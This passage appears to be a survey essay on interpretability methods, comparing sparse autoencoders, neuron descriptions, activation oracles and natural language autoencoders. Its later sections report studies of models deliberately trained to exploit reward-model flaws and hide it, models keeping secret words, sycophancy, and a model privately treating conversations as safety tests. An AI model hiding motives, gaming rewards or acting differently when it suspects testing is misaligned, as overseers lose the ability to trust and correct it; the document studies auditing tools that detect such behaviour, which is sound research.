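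The experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues better isolate the effects of dictionary size and architecture because they use the same supervised method to select latents throughout. Neither a much larger dictionary nor a newer architecture clearly improved probing. DeepMind's finetuning experiment suggests that the kind of training data matters more than either for some tasks.

### Concepts nobody has thought to label

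All three studies chose a concept in advance and tested how well each method could detect it or steer a model with it. *Position* (2025) argues that such tasks miss the main advantage of autoencoders, which is discovering unknown concepts. Someone auditing a model for bias, for example, may not know which concepts influence its decisions, and so can't label the examples needed to train a probe. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an interpretability researcher who blogs as agarriga likewise calls the turn against autoencoders an overcorrection, despite having found no use for them in their own research.

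DeepMind's question-mark latent is a small example of such a discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues found others. In a dataset of human and AI-generated text, a punctuation latent separated the two well because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent disagreed with many labels, and the labels were often wrong. A majority vote of three language models put the label error rate at 25%. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels. Its overall accuracy was about the same as the probe's, so it must have done worse on correctly labelled sentences.

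But Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that ordinary probes could reveal both problems too. When they ran the probe for AI-generated text over a large collection of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, as the latent had. Some of the sentences whose labels the grammar probe contradicted most confidently were mislabelled. An autoencoder still has a practical advantage, because it separates the difference between two classes into several latents, often with descriptions already available, while a probe gives only one direction. A probe also needs two classes to compare, so someone must already suspect where the interesting difference lies.

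Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability methods should beat standard baselines such as prompting and finetuning, though they accept that exploratory research has value without an immediate use. Researchers could apply a comparable standard to discovery by hiding an unusual behaviour in a model and measuring how often people find its cause with an autoencoder, with simpler tools, or with a language model trained to explain activations. Dictionary size could matter much more in that test than in probing. Probing tasks use concepts common enough for someone to have built a dataset, and a dictionary of 16,000 latents may already cover many of them. A rare concept that nobody has labelled is more likely to need a larger dictionary.

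## Spending compute on the explainer instead of the dictionary

Dictionary methods find concepts that nobody has labelled. They do this in two steps, first training a dictionary to find the atoms and then using a language model to describe them. Several groups have recently put most of their computation into the second step. One approach skips the dictionary and has AI agents describe the network's own neurons. Another trains a language model to read activations and explain them in words.

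### Describing the network's own neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons, the hidden units of a model's MLP layers, looked too hard to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay from Goodfire, argues that modern models are much easier to read and that the field misread the classic examples of superposition. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

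These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as ordinary generalisation, but a stricter judge might count two jobs.

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

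The first test measured sparsity. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, leaving 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used a similar number of latents per token, but at only one layer.

Tigges and colleagues next tested whether each neuron does one thing. They traced which earlier parts of the network drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

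Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
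- The agents wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% result is the least informative of these because random text is easy to reject. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. The description "the Titanic" would rule out almost any random passage, even though it misses those weaker activations. Random directions can also get decent descriptions, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with frozen encoders, and a team of agents might write better ones. A fair baseline would have the same agents describe random directions with the same effort.

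The simulation test is much harder to pass with a vague description, because it requires the right activation strength at the right token and measures the effect on the model. The test covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues find that these have most of the effect on the rest of the network.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders for tracing how a model produces an output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automated description, based on the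 texts that activate it, doesn't mention "John". Judged by what they add to the output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

Results on practical tasks resemble those for sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally performed better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. For steering, they roughly matched trained methods.

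### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons per token each had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family that doesn't use mixture-of-experts.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
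|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons required falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. Whether this makes larger models easier to interpret depends on whether the share or the absolute number matters more. The number matters more to someone who has to read an explanation of one prediction, and 286,000 neurons is far too many to read.

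The same figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons in total. Skipping the dictionary saves the compute needed to train it, but there are still as many units to describe as in a fairly large dictionary.

Some of the sparsity in Goodfire's model may come from its experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router sent each expert only a narrow range of text. They hadn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They also found that Goodfire's test leaves out one expert that processes every token. When that expert is included, the test keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, though the model needs only 12% if all its active neurons are ranked together.

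Another objection to such tests is that a description's success on familiar text proves little, because interpretability is meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). The post suggests testing descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes reading the prompt as a simple baseline, which an explanation should beat at predicting the model's behaviour.

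### Models that answer questions about activations

A description of a neuron or latent answers one question, which is when it is active. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about an activation. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, called the target. Its prompt contains a layer number, a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder token for each activation. At an early layer of the oracle, the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder:

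h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from any layer of the target have the same strength.

The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | What the oracle has to do | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Answer questions about the target's instructions, such as the tone it should use | A language model that can read the instructions |
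| Classification | Answer yes-or-no questions about a text | Seven labelled datasets |
| Context prediction | Predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations | The text itself |

Context prediction supplies about 60% of the examples and could supply far more, because it can use any text. Training takes little compute by the standards of language models, at 10 GPU hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 90 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

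To see whether more data helped, Karvonen and colleagues added the three training tasks one at a time and tested each version on kinds of questions the oracles hadn't been trained on. Oracles trained on all three did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Adding a task also adds examples, so the researchers separated the two effects on Qwen3-8B. With the total held at 400,000 examples, including context prediction improved most scores, even though it replaced more than half of the labelled questions. Increasing the total to a million improved them further.

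Variety and quantity of training data both helped, but the gains varied between models, and two sizes aren't enough to fit a scaling law. In one test, the researchers finetuned a model on invented biographies, gave it only a person's name, and asked the oracle for facts such as that person's favourite food. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, with no measurable difference between training mixtures.

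The main tests were auditing tasks on models finetuned to hide something. In the Taboo task, the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In a task where a model follows a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. The oracle also beat the best earlier tool, a sparse autoencoder, on a task about the user's gender. On a fourth task, identifying what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give, it tied with a specialised tool.

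The earlier methods needed pipelines tuned for each task, while the oracle answered a single question, chosen from two candidates. The oracle had never trained on activations from a finetuned model. But 21% is a low success rate, and for the encoded instruction, methods that only prompt the model did better than the oracle. An oracle trained only on system prompts roughly matched the best earlier tools on the three secret-keeping tasks, so the extra data was needed only to beat them.

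### The bitter lesson applied to interpretability

Advocates of this approach cite Sutton's essay. In a post about the oracles, Anthropic calls them "a bitter lesson-compliant approach to interpreting activations" because they improve with more and better training data. This suggests that researchers can improve them simply by producing more data. Researchers also don't need a new tool for each task, because an oracle can act as a probe for any property they can describe, whereas an ordinary probe detects only the property it was trained on.

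The broader proposal is to make interpretability a training objective. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct activations, then hope that its latents make sense to people. They train an oracle to give correct answers in plain language, so its training score is closer to what people want from it. An oracle also makes fewer assumptions about the network than dictionary learning does, since it can learn to read a feature of any shape. Sutton's argument applies more convincingly to oracles than to sparse autoencoders, whose encoders do little computation per activation.

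But someone still has to choose the questions, and that choice matters a lot. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed parts of the original recipe but trained every oracle on 50 million tokens. They tested the oracles on AObench, a new suite of 11 tests, with scores adjusted so that guessing gets zero.

| Recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
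| Original, with context prediction on the target's own reasoning | 0.274 |
| Original, with new questions and answers | 0.310 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

New questions helped most. Bauer and colleagues thought that many of the old questions were about details the activations probably didn't contain, so training on them would teach an oracle to guess. So they had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The answer had to be hard to work out from the text of the first half, but plausibly present in its activations.

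Reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 also raised the score by 0.025, and reading five neighbouring layers raised it by 0.05. Adding layers makes the input longer and training slower, and the researchers say a single well-chosen layer gives most of the benefit.

These gains came from better design with the same amount of training. Bauer and colleagues also warn against relying on the training loss. Loss on context prediction follows "a very strong scaling law", but an oracle can lower it by learning which words tend to occur together, and that may not help it answer questions about the model. Reconstruction error has the same weakness as a measure of sparse autoencoders.

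When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles could match simple linear probes fairly consistently but never clearly beat them.

### Vague and invented answers

An oracle has learned to produce an answer whether or not the activation contains one. Its answers are sometimes too vague to be wrong, such as a remark that the model is working on a problem, and sometimes include invented details. Bauer and colleagues' changes reduced both faults, raising the score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205 and the score for avoiding inventions from 68.8% to 84.6%. The two are linked, because a more specific answer has more chances to be wrong.

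Asking the same question several times also helps. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and accepted a word only if at least eight of the answers matched, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but this left four fifths of the cases without an answer.

Some apparent failures came from poor measurement. On a test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than guessing, because it kept answering "no". But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.83.

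Even correct answers can be misleading. An oracle trained to predict nearby text may use the activations to work out roughly what the text said, then answer as any language model could from the text alone. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion, and it doesn't help an auditor who already has the text. In an early experiment, they trained a model on the same task but gave it the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence, but a text-only model is the right control for text inversion.

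One test in AObench avoids the problem by giving the oracle activations from identical tokens preceded by different text. Any difference in the answers must then come from something other than those tokens. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this test, although an oracle could still pass it by recovering the earlier text.

### A sparse bottleneck for the explainer

Another way to make answers easier to trust is to limit what the explainer sees. In Predictive Concept Decoders, which Huang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, an encoder turns the activation into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder uses that list to answer questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes this sparse bottleneck as a way of forcing answers to have a mechanistic basis.

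The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, but the decoder is a language model that answers questions rather than a matrix that rebuilds the activation. Training therefore favours concepts that are useful for answering. If a text is about French law, the encoder might activate one concept for French and one for law. A researcher who doubts the answer can see which concepts the decoder received, remove one, and ask again.

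The bottleneck limits the evidence the decoder receives but can't stop it from adding unsupported details. Given only the concepts "French" and "law", a decoder could still output that the text is about a divorce case. The concepts also need descriptions, which can be wrong in all the ways that descriptions of latents can.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Oracles and concept decoders both need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this with a natural language autoencoder, which has the same goal as a sparse autoencoder but uses text as its code. One language model, the verbaliser V, writes a description z of an activation y. Another, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

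‖y − R(z)‖², where z is a sample from V(y)

with every activation scaled to length 1.

Both models start as copies of the target, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and summarises what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict activations from the summaries. This gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4.
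2. The verbaliser then trains by reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward for those that the reconstructor can turn back into something close to the original. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions. An added penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from readable text.

The first stage matters because the loss doesn't require the text to make sense. In some early runs without this stage, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To check for hidden codes in the finished system, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

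Explained variance reached 0.6 to 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount. These figures aren't comparable with those of sparse autoencoders, because a description of up to 500 tokens can hold much more information than a few dozen coefficients.

The descriptions also became more informative during training. On five tests with known answers, such as identifying facts about the user that the text implies, scores rose for all three Claude models studied. Some gains were small, such as an increase from 83% to 86% accuracy on one classification test for Claude Opus 4.6.

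But the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training, and the writing got worse. The example with three atoms suggests one reason. Scaled to length 1, the activation for a French legal text is (0.71, 0.71). Suppose the reconstructor has learned the right activation for every description. The description "French" alone gives (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.59, while "Quebec" gives (0.8, 0.6), with an error of 0.02. The false description gets nearly the full reward because Quebec's direction is close to the right one.

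This fits the mistakes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, the verbaliser's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones.

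After training, the method also takes far more compute to run than a sparse autoencoder, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or nearly 600 GPU hours.

The researchers also took verbalisers from several points in training and finetuned them into oracles that answer questions. All of them beat a model without verbaliser training, but those with more reinforcement learning weren't consistently better. Training a model to reproduce the preceding text was often about as good and took less compute.

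### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help an auditor. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included an invented Oxford study listing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Those other researchers then taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

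AI agents investigated the model with different sets of tools. An agent succeeded if it found the root cause of the model's quirks, which is that the model has learned about flaws in reward models and exploits them. Agents with natural language autoencoders could do this without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably improve the success rate in any setting. They had features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of exploiting reward models.

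This is one of the clearest cases where a trained explainer found something that a dictionary missed. Both tools had trained on general text that didn't include the invented study, but the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. Using those weights is fair, since an auditor would normally have access to them. But it makes the result harder to interpret, because the verbaliser could be drawing on knowledge in its weights and not on the activation. A useful control would be to give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5.

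The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model flaws. Verbalisers trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, although they often mentioned particular quirks. In a real audit, an auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

Simple text search was also a strong alternative to the descriptions. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data, which included the invented study, usually found the study almost immediately, and the descriptions gave them no benefit. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found, but mainly helped them connect a quirk with its cause.

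Anthropic has also used the method on a problem that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case where it answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any obvious reason to. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They then found such examples in the data. The discovery is convincing because the final evidence came from the training data and doesn't depend on the descriptions being accurate.

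### Checking a fluent explanation

A sparse feature is in one respect easier to check than a written explanation, because a fixed formula determines its activation on any token. A researcher can find every passage in a corpus where the feature is active and compare those passages with its description. If the description is wrong, the researcher only has to correct it once. A verbaliser writes a new explanation for each activation, and can write a different one for the same activation the next time, so finding a false sentence in one explanation doesn't correct the others.

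Claims about the input are the easiest to check because the researcher has the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, among these claims, broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the explanations for themes. But the main reason to use the method is to learn what the model represents but does not write in its output, and it is unclear whether these findings also hold for claims about that.

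Researchers can test an explanation causally by editing it. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the explanation suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match. They then rebuilt one activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

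A second edit is better evidence that the explanations capture more than the next word. The model had been told to give an odd number, but it could also see in its instructions that even numbers would be rewarded, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Researchers can run similar tests on sparse features, but they first have to find a suitable feature.

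Some claims have no direct test, such as a claim about how often Opus 4.6 represents a conversation as a safety test without mentioning it. To estimate this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation suggested that the model represented the conversation as a safety test. They counted more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The figure for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, which came from two conversations about designing tests.

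Two checks tested whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. The count fell when the tests were made more realistic, though some differences were within noise. Steering the model towards or away from treating the conversation as a test also moved the count in the expected direction. These checks support comparisons between conditions, but not the percentages themselves. On one evaluation, the measure was even lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested.

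A deeper worry in Anthropic's post is that oracles may be "too expressive". Suppose a model has picked up several clues about a user but hasn't combined them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine them itself and report that the model represents the user as Irish. This is a new form of Anthropic's 2023 objection that classical algorithms may be "too strong". It applies much more strongly to oracles, because a language model with billions of parameters can do far more inference than matching pursuit.

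Sparse features have some of the same problem, because a language model usually writes their descriptions too. The approaches can also be combined. In the audit of Opus 4.6, researchers used explanations to form a hypothesis about why the model had ignored a tool's result, then tested it by tracing the effects of sparse features. Anthropic's post suggests using oracles on the part of each activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, where there are no features to describe.
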